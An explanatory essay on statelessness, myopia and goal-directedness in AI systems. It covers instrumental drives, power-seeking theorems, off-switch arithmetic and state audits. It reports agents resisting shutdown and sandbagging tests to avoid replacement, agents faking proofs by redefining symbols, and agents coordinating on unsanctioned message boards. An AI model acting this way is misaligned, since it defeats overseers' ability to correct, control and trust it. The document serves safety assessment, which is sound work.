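# Statelessness, myopia and goal-directedness as distinct properties of AI systems

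## The three properties and the safety claim built on them

Statelessness, myopia and goal-directedness are separate properties of AI systems. A stateless system carries nothing over from one request to the next. A myopic system optimises only over a short horizon. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their outcomes, so its choice changes when the consequences change. Arguments about AI safety often treat one of these properties as if it implied another. A common argument is that a system that handles each request separately has no lasting objectives, and therefore has no reason to resist shutdown or gather resources. Both inferences move from one property to another, and whether they are sound depends on fairly exact definitions.

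### Calls, rewards and horizons

Most current AI systems have a trained model at their core, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. One run of this procedure is a call, and the model's working memory disappears when the call ends. State is information from earlier calls that can change what the system does on a later call, such as notes that a program writes on Monday and reads on Tuesday. Without state, the output depends only on the current input, the fixed weights and chance (many models pick partly at random among likely continuations).

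A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each input. "Switch the heating on below 19 degrees" is a policy, and so is the rule a language model uses to pick its next word. A system with a policy may or may not have a memory, a long horizon or a goal.

Developers produce policies by training, which means adjusting the weights until the outputs improve by some measure. In reinforcement learning that measure is a reward, a number that scores how well things went, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. An episode is a sequence of steps from a starting point to an end, such as one game of chess, and it can contain a single reward or many. A chess program may get its only reward when the game is over. Where rewards arrive step by step, the designers have to settle how much the later ones count, and they usually do it with a discount factor, γ, between 0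 and 1. Training then aims for a high value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward ten steps after the next one keeps about nine-tenths of its weight. At 0.9 it keeps about a third, and at 0 only r₁ counts at all. The horizon is how far ahead outcomes count in what a system optimises, and "myopic" means that it is short. The word can describe the training, the values of the finished system or how far ahead it thinks, and these need not agree.

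The reward a system is trained on can differ from what the system pursues in use, because training and use are different stages. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before deploying it, after which reward no longer changes them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler illustrates the gap with DeepMind's work on agents that learn several Atari games. The games keep score on incompatible scales, so the researchers could not add the scores up as one kind of value and had to keep adjusting them to get a useful training signal. Reward there is information for the training algorithm, and the trained agent need not pursue it. This argument leaves open that some trained systems do end up pursuing something like their reward.

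### Three systems that pull the properties apart

A chess engine that receives a single position and returns a move has no state if it keeps nothing from earlier positions or games. It still has a long horizon, because it searches many moves ahead, towards the end of the game. It also has a goal, because it picks the move that leads to the best result. If the rules changed so that pawns captured straight ahead, and the search were updated to match, the engine would often pick a different move, because the same moves would now lead to different outcomes.

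Suppose a program chooses which advertisement a website shows each day. It keeps a record of every click for years and uses all of it to predict which advertisement will draw the most clicks today. It has a lot of state, and it has a goal, since a change in the predicted clicks changes its choice. But its discount factor is 0, so it gives no weight to clicks after today. It will never show an untested advertisement just to find out how well it does, because that knowledge would help only on later days, while any clicks lost today count against the choice.

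A logging program writes a numbered line to a file whenever someone opens a door. The number on the thousandth line depends on the 999 before it, so the program has state. But it has no goal, and would write the same line even if nobody read the file or if writing it set off the fire alarm. Such a system is consequence-blind, meaning that it produces its outputs without regard to their effects on the world. It also has no horizon to measure, because it optimises nothing.

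A chess engine can have an objective without having memory, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer "no objectives" from "no memory". The engine is also harmless, but this may be because everything it optimises is on the board, not because it lacks memory. Early work on instrumental drives began with an imagined chess player whose optimisation extended beyond the board.

### Where the idea of instrumental drives comes from

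An instrumental drive is a tendency to seek something, such as continued operation or resources, because it helps with many different goals. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in conversation around 1990 that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) developed the idea into a general argument and supplied the name. By "drives" he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design.

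The steps are easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk Omohundro gave in Memphis in March 2008. He starts with self-improvement. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient performs better for the rest of its existence, so the change serves almost any goal. But a mistake that altered its goal would do lasting damage by its present standards, so the system has reason to study itself closely and make its goals explicit before modifying itself.

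Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and money only to return to where they started. A system that removes every such inconsistency will act as if it maximised a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It will then protect that function, with a few odd exceptions that Omohundro lists, because a different function would direct all its later actions towards different outcomes.

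The last two drives worry people most. A chess robot "plays no more games of chess" once someone switches it off, so it acts to prevent that. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it also tries to get more of them, with no built-in concern for whoever has them now.

The phrase "any design" is a little misleading. Omohundro's argument applies whether a system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But he defines an intelligent system at the outset as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, so the argument does not cover systems without goals.

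In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more cautiously, as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom names five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. His argument for self-preservation starts from the condition that the agent has a final goal which "extends some way into the future". He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people file tax returns for instrumental reasons, but nobody speaks of a drive to do it. The word is still used, and it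 is harmless as long as it means a tendency with an instrumental reason behind it.

### Drexler's alternative: services without a lasting agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* was Drexler's reply to the picture of advanced AI as a single self-improving agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing pool of systems that each perform some task and together can do whatever a general intelligence could, including developing new services. His favourite example is a translation system, which maps input text to output text. To translate well, it might draw on more knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics than any human translator has, but its task ends when the output is complete. Building a better translation system is also a task that ends, and a different system can do it.

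Drexler builds the case from Bostrom's own theses. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a superintelligent system can have a goal that stops at the end of a sentence. The convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals but not all of them, and Drexler takes that range to be goals of indefinite scope and duration. In a bounded task, pursuing the longer-term subgoals "would offer no net benefit, and indeed, would waste resources". Developers who optimise for speed and economy therefore discourage both such behaviour and the planning that would lead to it.

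In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep rechecking the count forever if it has no reason to conserve resources. A modest goal is therefore not enough on its own, and the agent also needs a reason to limit its effort. Drexler includes one in his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back over two years of his articles. There, the typical assignment comes with a deadline and a budget, and optimising means consuming less.

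Large undertakings, such as a space programme that runs for decades, look harder to fit into this scheme. Drexler proposes running them the way institutions already do, so that no component needs the whole project as its goal. Competing models propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out steps within a set authority and budget, and further systems monitor the results.

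The later essays add an argument based on how animals and AI systems originate. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else that animals do. Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that machine learning instead favours weights that reduce error on tasks and does not target the system's own persistence. The default result is "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role. He concedes that language models learn from text by and about people who want to keep living and to gain power, and that they can reproduce those patterns when the context evokes them.

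In its strongest form, the claim is that useful work of any size breaks down into tasks with limits on time and resources, and that systems of any ability can do those tasks. A system gets no reward for staying switched on after such a task ends, and no agent remains with an unfinished aim. Drexler adds in *The Resource Frame* that those who think danger comes with capability must show it for every sufficiently capable AI, while he needs only some workable designs that avoid it. This makes his position easier to defend but less useful to an assessor, who must judge one particular system and cannot infer its safety from the existence of safe designs.

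### Which property carries Drexler's argument

The safety claim depends mostly on the short horizon, which here includes limits on scope and resources as well as time, and secondarily on the absence of goals. Drexler observes that systems which prove theorems or translate books are often not agents in any conventional sense, so a thesis about agents does not apply to them.

Drexler's safety argument depends very little on statelessness. *Reframing Superintelligence* discusses it in a chapter on the danger that several powerful question-answering systems might collude to deceive their users. Applying a fixed, memory-free copy of a system to each problem yields a series of "history-blind, single-move decisions", which make collusion harder. Drexler does not use the same point against self-preservation or resource-gathering. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* does stress that a frozen model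 performs without modifying itself, but a model with fixed weights can still read its old notes. He even expects that longer tasks will call for persistent world models and accumulated skills, and he thinks systems can have these without any drive to preserve a self. His closest term to "handles each request separately" is "episodic", where the goal ends with the request. The separation matters to his argument because it limits the system's goal.

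Popular versions of the claim separate the three properties less carefully. In a passage of *What Does AI Want?* that cites Drexler, the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls the goals of digital systems "myopic" and "narrow", denies that the systems want anything beyond what people have programmed into them, and adds that without questions to answer they will sit there until the end of time. The first remark is about horizon, the second about goals, and the third about idleness. Idleness is different from statelessness, because a program with ten years of records can also sit idle between requests. Drexler also later remarked that the title of his own essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025) "drops important qualifiers".

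One of those qualifiers is that people could still build dangerous agents. Drexler wrote in 2019 that advanced services could be used to make general, autonomous, self-modifying systems that might pose catastrophic risks. He also warned that linked services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, since "there is no bright line between agents and non-agents". One of his examples is a reinforcement-learning system with read and write access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could profit from a bet on falling prices by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. In his later essays, Drexler still accepts that instrumental convergence arguments are correct given their conditions. He lists ways those conditions might arise, including reinforcement learning through interaction with an environment and architectures that keep a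 goal in place over time.

### The order of checks

An assessor should first work out what a drive would require in the particular system, because the later steps are checks for those requirements. The assessor should check for state next, because engineers can largely trace it by inspection if they examine the whole deployed system and not only the model inside it. If they find none, the assessor still has to ask whether the same weights could pursue the same goal afresh on every call, as the chess engine does.

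Horizon takes more effort to assess. The assessor needs to find out which kind of short-sightedness the developers are claiming and how they set the episodes and discounting in training, then test whether the trained system is as short-sighted as its training. Goal-directedness is best assessed after horizon, because researchers disagree most about how to measure it and the earlier findings narrow down which goals are worth testing for. The assessor needs all of these results to say which property, if any, impedes a drive.

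## Working out what an instrumental drive requires

A robot that jams its own off switch by accident has no instrumental drive to stay on, because such a drive requires a reason for staying on. A system must meet four conditions before it can have such a drive.

1. It chooses actions for their outcomes. The door logger described earlier might overwrite the file that controls its off switch, but it would do the same if that file controlled the lights.
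2. It values some outcome that comes after the drive has repaid its cost. Guarding a switch takes time or effort now and helps only later.
3. Some action open to it improves that outcome. If a chess engine can output nothing except legal moves, it has no way to protect its power supply.
4. It can tell that the action improves the outcome, because it predicts the effect or learned about it in training.

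A system that meets all four requirements has a reason to take an action, but it may still not take it, because the action may damage something else it values or another action may serve it better.

The conditions apply to gathering resources as well as to survival. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent that acts in several regions of a universe and cares only about their final state. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it ties up some resources in a region, then returns them all with some extra, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. An agent with no interest in the region loses nothing by carrying out such a plan, and it gains if the extra resources make a better result possible elsewhere. Because this agent cares only about the final state, it doesn't matter how long the resources take to come back. Most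 real systems give less weight to later outcomes or ignore those past some point, so for them we also need to work out whether the gain comes soon enough.

### The off-switch example

A hypothetical machine receives a reward of 1 for each step it works. After each step of work, its operators switch it off with probability one half, and from then on it receives nothing. The machine can instead spend a step disabling the switch, receiving 0 for that step and 1 for every later step.

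This is a simplified version of a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small environments for learning agents. An agent crossing a grid reaches a tile that freezes it half the time, unless it has first taken a detour to press a button. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if the agent isn't frozen, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. If a frozen run scores nothing, the direct route averages 21, so the agent does much better by taking the detour.

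For the machine, the answer depends on the discount factor γ. Let W be the value of always working. The machine earns 1 now, and half the time it is still running one step later and faces the same situation again. This means that

W = 1 + 0.5γW, so W = 1/(1 − 0.5γ).

Disabling the switch is worth

D = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

Disabling is worth more than working (D > W) when γ² − 4γ + 2 < 0, which means γ must exceed 2 − √2, or about 0.586. At γ = 0.5, working is worth 1.33 and disabling 1. At γ = 0.9, working is worth 1.82 and disabling 9.

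The machine gains nothing by working for a while and disabling the switch later. As long as the switch is live, it faces the same choice at every step, so an option that is best now will also be best later. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent that can confront the humans who might shut it down should do so immediately or never. It also treats the risk of shutdown as additional discounting. If the agent survives each step with probability 1 − p, its effective discount factor is γ(1 − p), and disabling the switch raises this to γ. The "now or never" result depends on conditions staying the same over time, so an agent that was growing more capable might have reason to wait.

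Some systems have a fixed horizon instead of a discount factor. They count every reward in full up to a certain step and ignore everything after it.

| Steps that count | Always working | Disabling first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 9 |

Disabling the switch is worse than leaving it alone over two steps but better over three. A short horizon therefore blocks a drive only if it ends before acting on the drive produces a net gain, and here three steps is already too long. A machine whose horizon moves, so that it always looks three steps ahead, has reason to disable the switch whenever the switch is active. In an episode that ends after three steps, the machine has that reason only on the first step, because too little time remains afterwards.

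The more likely shutdown is, the sooner disabling the switch becomes worthwhile. For a general shutdown probability p, the same algebra gives a threshold of γ = 1/(1 + √p). Even a machine that faces certain shutdown after its next step of work has no reason to disable the switch if γ is below 0.5. If the risk is one in a hundred per step, the threshold rises to about 0.91. With a fixed horizon and the same risk, disabling the switch becomes worthwhile at fifteen steps.

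The horizon required also depends on the drive. Suppose the machine, with its switch now disabled, can buy a tool that costs 3 and adds 0.5 to its earnings on every later step. The purchase pays only if 0.5γ/(1 − γ) is more than 3, which requires γ above 6/7, or about 0.857. At γ = 0.7 the machine would disable its switch but not buy the tool. An assessor who knows a system's horizon still has to compare it with the horizon each drive requires.

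### Whether memory belongs on the list

None of the four conditions mentions earlier calls. To test whether one should, suppose that the machine is stateless but its input shows whether the switch is live. The rule "disable the switch if it is live, otherwise work" earns as much as any rule could. The machine doesn't need to remember what it did, because its input shows the result. When the input shows everything relevant, an optimal policy provably needs no memory. Formal models of drives often need none either. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), for instance, an agent ranks the situations it could move into next without regard to its own past choices.

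Memory starts to matter if the input looks the same whether the switch is live or dead. Suppose again that γ = 0.9, and that disabling a dead switch wastes a step. A stateless machine that makes the same choice every time does best by always working, which is worth 1.82, because it would earn nothing by always going for the switch. A stateless machine that chooses at random, going for the switch on 35% of steps and working on the others, can expect about 3.8, compared with 9 for a machine with memory.

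Without memory, this machine can earn less than half of what it otherwise could, but it still has reason to disable the switch. Memory can affect whether a useful plan is available to a system and whether the system can tell when to act, but both of those conditions are already on the list, so memory is not a fifth. A finding that a system keeps no state is evidence against a drive mainly when the system's input leaves out facts that the drive depends on.

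### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The machine in the example has one known goal. For systems whose goals nobody knows yet, theorists have asked what would suit most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, which consist of a finite list of states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent always knows its current state and follows an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats on discounted reward.

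They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The average runs over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the paper's main example, an agent can go left, go right or enter a permanent shutdown state. The room on the right has two places where the agent can stay. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

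The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, which is determined by taking any reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way and counting which action is optimal more often. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified version of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, or the player gets a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so staying alive is optimal under most assignments.

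The discount factor determines how much Turner and colleagues can prove. One result holds for every γ from 0 to 1. If the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Few environments have the exact symmetry this requires. At γ = 0, "at least as many" can mean a tie, because only the next state's reward counts, however many options lie beyond it. The shutdown result applies to many more environments, but it is about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1.

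In the three-way example, shutdown is the best choice for one random reward function in three at γ = 0, because there are three next states. When only the long-run average matters, the share falls below one in four, because shutdown must then yield more reward than three other places where the agent could settle. Turner and colleagues show that moves that lead towards greater power at γ = 1 still do so when γ is slightly lower. They leave it to future work to show that such moves also remain optimal. They do not prove a strict tendency to avoid shutdown for an agent that counts only the next reward.

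Moving toward more power is also not always optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, describes a small environment in which one direction gives the agent a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3. The more powerful direction is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

Real systems are rarely optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli show that optimality is not required. Their theorem requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to death has n counterparts that lead to survival, and no two deadly settings share a counterpart, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A procedure that picks an ending at random also meets this condition, but one that always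 picks death does not.

Their discussion of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* illustrates two of the conditions for a drive. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. A procedure that can be retargeted only among moves will choose one of the other four under most settings, and the player will die. If the procedure can be retargeted among outcomes, it will usually climb down, because most outcomes can be reached only by the ladder. The tendency to survive thus depends on choosing moves for their outcomes, and also on knowing about those outcomes. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, explored too poorly to find its way out of the first room, so no reward placed in other rooms could have drawn it there.

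Turner and Tadepalli themselves say that retargetability over actions is less worrying, though also less useful, and that their results do not apply to systems that nobody can retarget. Other exceptions are possible by design, and one short-horizon design has been proved indifferent to outside power.

### Thorstad's objection

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) does not dispute the proofs but argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs something stronger. Thorstad separates three claims: that some means, such as money or power, would help to achieve many goals; that many intelligent agents would pursue those means; and that many would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught,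 because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

On this view, the theorems support, at most, claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also suggest that optimal agents with γ near 1 would gather resources at the expense of others, but they label this a conjecture. Their definition of power does not settle whether agents would do this, because even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in their sense, since it wants to be in a good position to save them.

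*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives a newer version of the argument that concentrates on the counting of states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If we accept this, adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If we reply instead that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then we can learn little about shutdown from the number of states either. The counting is weakest here, because whoever draws the diagram decides whether shutdown is one state or a thousand.

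The shuffling of rewards raises a similar problem. Someone may value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the helper avoided becoming one by luck, and adding blackmail and murder to the options does not make crime more likely. Thorstad argues that training likewise pushes a system towards some values and away from others, so counting all possible values is little help in predicting the likely ones. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard.

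To support the claim that current models understand such matters, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about conduct, because a model may not do what it says it would do.

The objection does not apply to the off-switch example, because that calculation starts from a known objective, horizon and set of actions and so needs no assumption about most goals. The example also concerns a modest drive, which can matter to an assessor long before anything threatens humanity.

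### Replies and later formal work

Tarsney gives the main formal reply, which uses neither discounted rewards nor Markov decision processes. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and its goals are values assigned at random to the final outcomes. Its power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. A surviving agent could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others available. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger range. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some sacrifice or risk to get it.

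Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that for such choices, no complete ranking of the options by power can predict what random agents do. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving an even chance of the other two. The other option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that likes two of the outcomes equally and dislikes the third prefers the first option, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives only a 4/5 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives a 3/5 chance of that outcome rather than 1/2. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices.

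The prediction becomes stronger as an agent nears the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, since that ability serves almost every goal. It may be of little use in a world with many powerful actors, where grabbing power is risky. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems resemble random ones, so the central disagreement with Thorstad remains open. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point about the earlier theorems, which describe tendencies across possible goals rather than "facts about any fixed agent".

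A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley does apply to a fixed agent. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates it, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button over what it expects if someone does will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from later choices to earlier ones. The paper questions whether the theorem supports any conclusion about catastrophe. The theorem is still useful to an assessor, because it shifts the question from how many goals favour survival to what the particular system prefers.

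### Self-preservation by other routes

Experiments on current agents show that an agent can resist shutdown without any concern for itself. *SurvAIval* (2026) measured self-preservation in agents that use tools over many turns. When agents showed it, they mentioned what would happen to themselves in 37% of cases, gave the task as a reason in 30%, and gave the interests of other people in 19%. One coding agent, asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory, showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. In another test, agents deliberately answered questions wrongly in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. In both tests the behaviour changed with the consequences, as expected of a system that chooses actions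 for their outcomes.

A system might also come to value staying on as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this could happen even when people want the system to shut down. A system that confuses steps towards shutdown with shutdown itself may get reward for each step, and stay on to get more. This drive is not instrumental, so it does not depend on a later benefit. The reward for staying on arrives at every step, so a short horizon need not prevent it.

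## Checking where a system keeps state

A vendor may call an assistant stateless when only the underlying model is. The assistant is a product built around the model, with a database, a record of past conversations and perhaps permission to edit files, and any of these can carry information from one call to the next. Statelessness matters mainly because the model lacks any earlier information that its input leaves out, so an assessor has to find out what reaches the input and how.

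The word "stateless" causes some of the confusion. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) uses it to mean only that the weights stay fixed during ordinary use. Lin says some people wrongly think a chatbot learns from every conversation and remembers everything, while others wrongly think it produces each reply in isolation. To avoid both mistakes, Lin recommends asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it.

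### Where state can lie

Weights rarely change from one call to the next, but they can change over months. Providers may log conversations and train later models on the logs, which means a conversation in March can affect an answer in September. A week-long test cannot detect this, so the assessor needs the provider's policy on keeping and reusing logs.

In some newer designs, even the bare model has state, because it changes during use. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several, including Titans, which updates some of its own parameters while it processes text. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a fixed-size internal state that changes after each query and response and influences the next prediction.

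Most chatbots carry a conversation forward in the context, which is the text that goes into each call. When a user sends a tenth message, the product sends the model that message along with its stored transcript of the nine earlier exchanges. The model, which has kept nothing from the earlier calls, processes the whole text afresh.

The context can also contain text that the user never sees. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to developer documentation that Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) checked in November 2026 for *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Anthropic's interface removes earlier reasoning from the conversation for older Claude models but keeps it by default for newer ones. OpenAI's guidance describes conversations that drop the reasoning after each turn, though developers can choose to send it back in. Two products built on the same model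 can therefore differ in whether they have a private store, so the assessor has to look at the requests each product actually sends.

The key-value cache is another place where a system might keep state, but it adds no information between calls. It stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and providers sometimes reuse it when two requests begin with the same words. Its contents are determined entirely by that text and the weights, so if a model picks a number without writing it down, the cache does not preserve the number for a later call.

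Product memory is whatever the product stores outside the model and inserts into later inputs, such as user profiles, documents and notes. OpenAI's ChatGPT stores "saved memories" and draws on past chats to personalise new ones. Many memory systems insert only the notes that seem relevant to the current request, so a stored fact may affect the answer to one question but not the next.

The last place is the outside world, including files, code, messages and the outputs of other agents. A system with no memory of its own can change things there and respond to the changes later. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that wrote mathematical proofs for a computer to check. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the theorem trivially true. It saved the trick in its own memory for future runs. The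 platform also automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

That platform's designers built the library on purpose, but agents can also find stores that nobody intended. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI had cleared an earlier board without noticing it, and that the agents eventually set up another. An inventory of only the stores in the design documents would have missed both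 boards.

### Models in loops

Agent products use these stores heavily. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds each input, calls the model, carries out any action specified in the model's output (such as a web search), and adds the result to the next input. It repeats this until the task is done. The model remains a function without memory, and the harness manages state.

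In most harnesses, the context grows until it reaches the model's limit. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained a model to manage the context itself. It can load a piece of a long document, write the important facts into a notebook, and then delete the original text from its context. They trained it first on worked examples from a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct, finished answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for one that was unfinished or in the wrong format. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long research tasks, their models scored up to 52%, compared with about 5% for ordinary versions.

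The state in what Liu and colleagues call a "stateful language model" is in the notebook and the edited history, which the harness feeds back on every round. The weights are fixed, as in any other model. Deleting text makes the system harder to assess, because the final context may no longer contain the passage that led to a note, even though the note still affects what the system does. An auditor therefore needs a full log of the input to every call. The size of the improvement suggests that developers have good commercial reasons to add state to stateless models.

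### The repeated-request test

Inspection can miss a place where a system keeps state, so it also helps to test for the effects of state. The assessor gives the system two different histories, sends the same request many times after each history, and compares the two sets of answers. If nothing carries over, they should differ only by chance.

Suppose that in one history the operators tell an office assistant that they will replace the printer on Friday, and in the other that they will replace the assistant. The assessor then opens a new conversation and asks whether the backup or the weekly report should run first. After the printer history the assistant picks the backup in 100 of 200 answers, and after the other history in 128 of 200. The shares are 0.50 and 0.64, a difference of 0.14. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is

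√(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.64 × 0.36/200) ≈ 0.049.

The difference of 0.14 is about 2.9 standard errors from zero (z = 0.14/0.049). If history had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about four times in a thousand. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 0.04 to 0.24.

The calculation assumes that the 400 answers are independent. Every request becomes part of the system's history, so the two-hundredth answer may reflect the 199 before it. To prevent this, the assessor should start each repetition from a clean copy of the system and replay the history there. The assessor should also mix the two conditions in random order, because a provider might update the model halfway through the test, and the resulting change in answers could look like memory. An assessor who tries twenty different requests should expect about one to give a z beyond 2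 by chance.

A clear difference shows that state exists but not where it is. To locate it, the assessor can repeat the test with one store removed at a time, for example by switching off the product's memory or restoring the original files. The result also does not show motive. An assistant that puts the backup first may be protecting itself or following the ordinary advice to back up data before a system change.

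Finding no difference is less conclusive than finding one. If the assistant had picked the backup 100 times out of 200 after each history, the true difference could still be nearly 0.10 in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, the assessor needs about 1,600 answers per history, and to detect a difference of 0.02 with the same probability, about 9,800. Rare behaviour is even harder to detect, because a system that does something in one call out of a hundred on average will quite often not do it at all in 200 calls.

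Collecting more answers doesn't reveal stored state if the test never causes the system to use it. A memory system that retrieves notes by relevance may hold a note about a planned replacement but not retrieve it for a question about backups. A test environment may lack the shared folder that the deployed system can write to. The assessor can reduce these gaps by varying the histories and requests and by testing the complete product, but still needs to inspect where the system keeps state.

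### What Hangman shows about hidden choices

Long conversations can make a chatbot seem to have a private memory, because the transcript keeps it consistent. In Hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters, so the host needs a fact that the transcript does not yet contain. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, use the game to prove a limit on what they call public-only chat agents. Such an agent draws its reply in round t from a distribution

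π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where Hₜ₋₁ is the public transcript so far and xₜ is the user's new message. The theorem states that no agent of this kind can guarantee two things at once. One is that the transcript leaves at least two secrets possible until the rules of the game settle the matter. The other is that every reply fits one fixed secret.

Suppose the board shows "ca_" and both "cat" and "can" fit everything so far. The player guesses T. The host must say yes if its word is "cat" and no if it is "can". But the transcript is the same in both cases and the host has nothing else to go on, so even if it chooses replies at random, it says yes with the same probability in both. To always answer correctly, it would have to say yes with probability 1 for "cat" and 0 for "can".

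Baldelli and colleagues tested this with a version of the repeated-request test. After four turns they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was some particular candidate that fitted the board. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. They ran 50 games for each combination of model and memory, with these pass rates in per cent:

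| What the model sees besides the transcript | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
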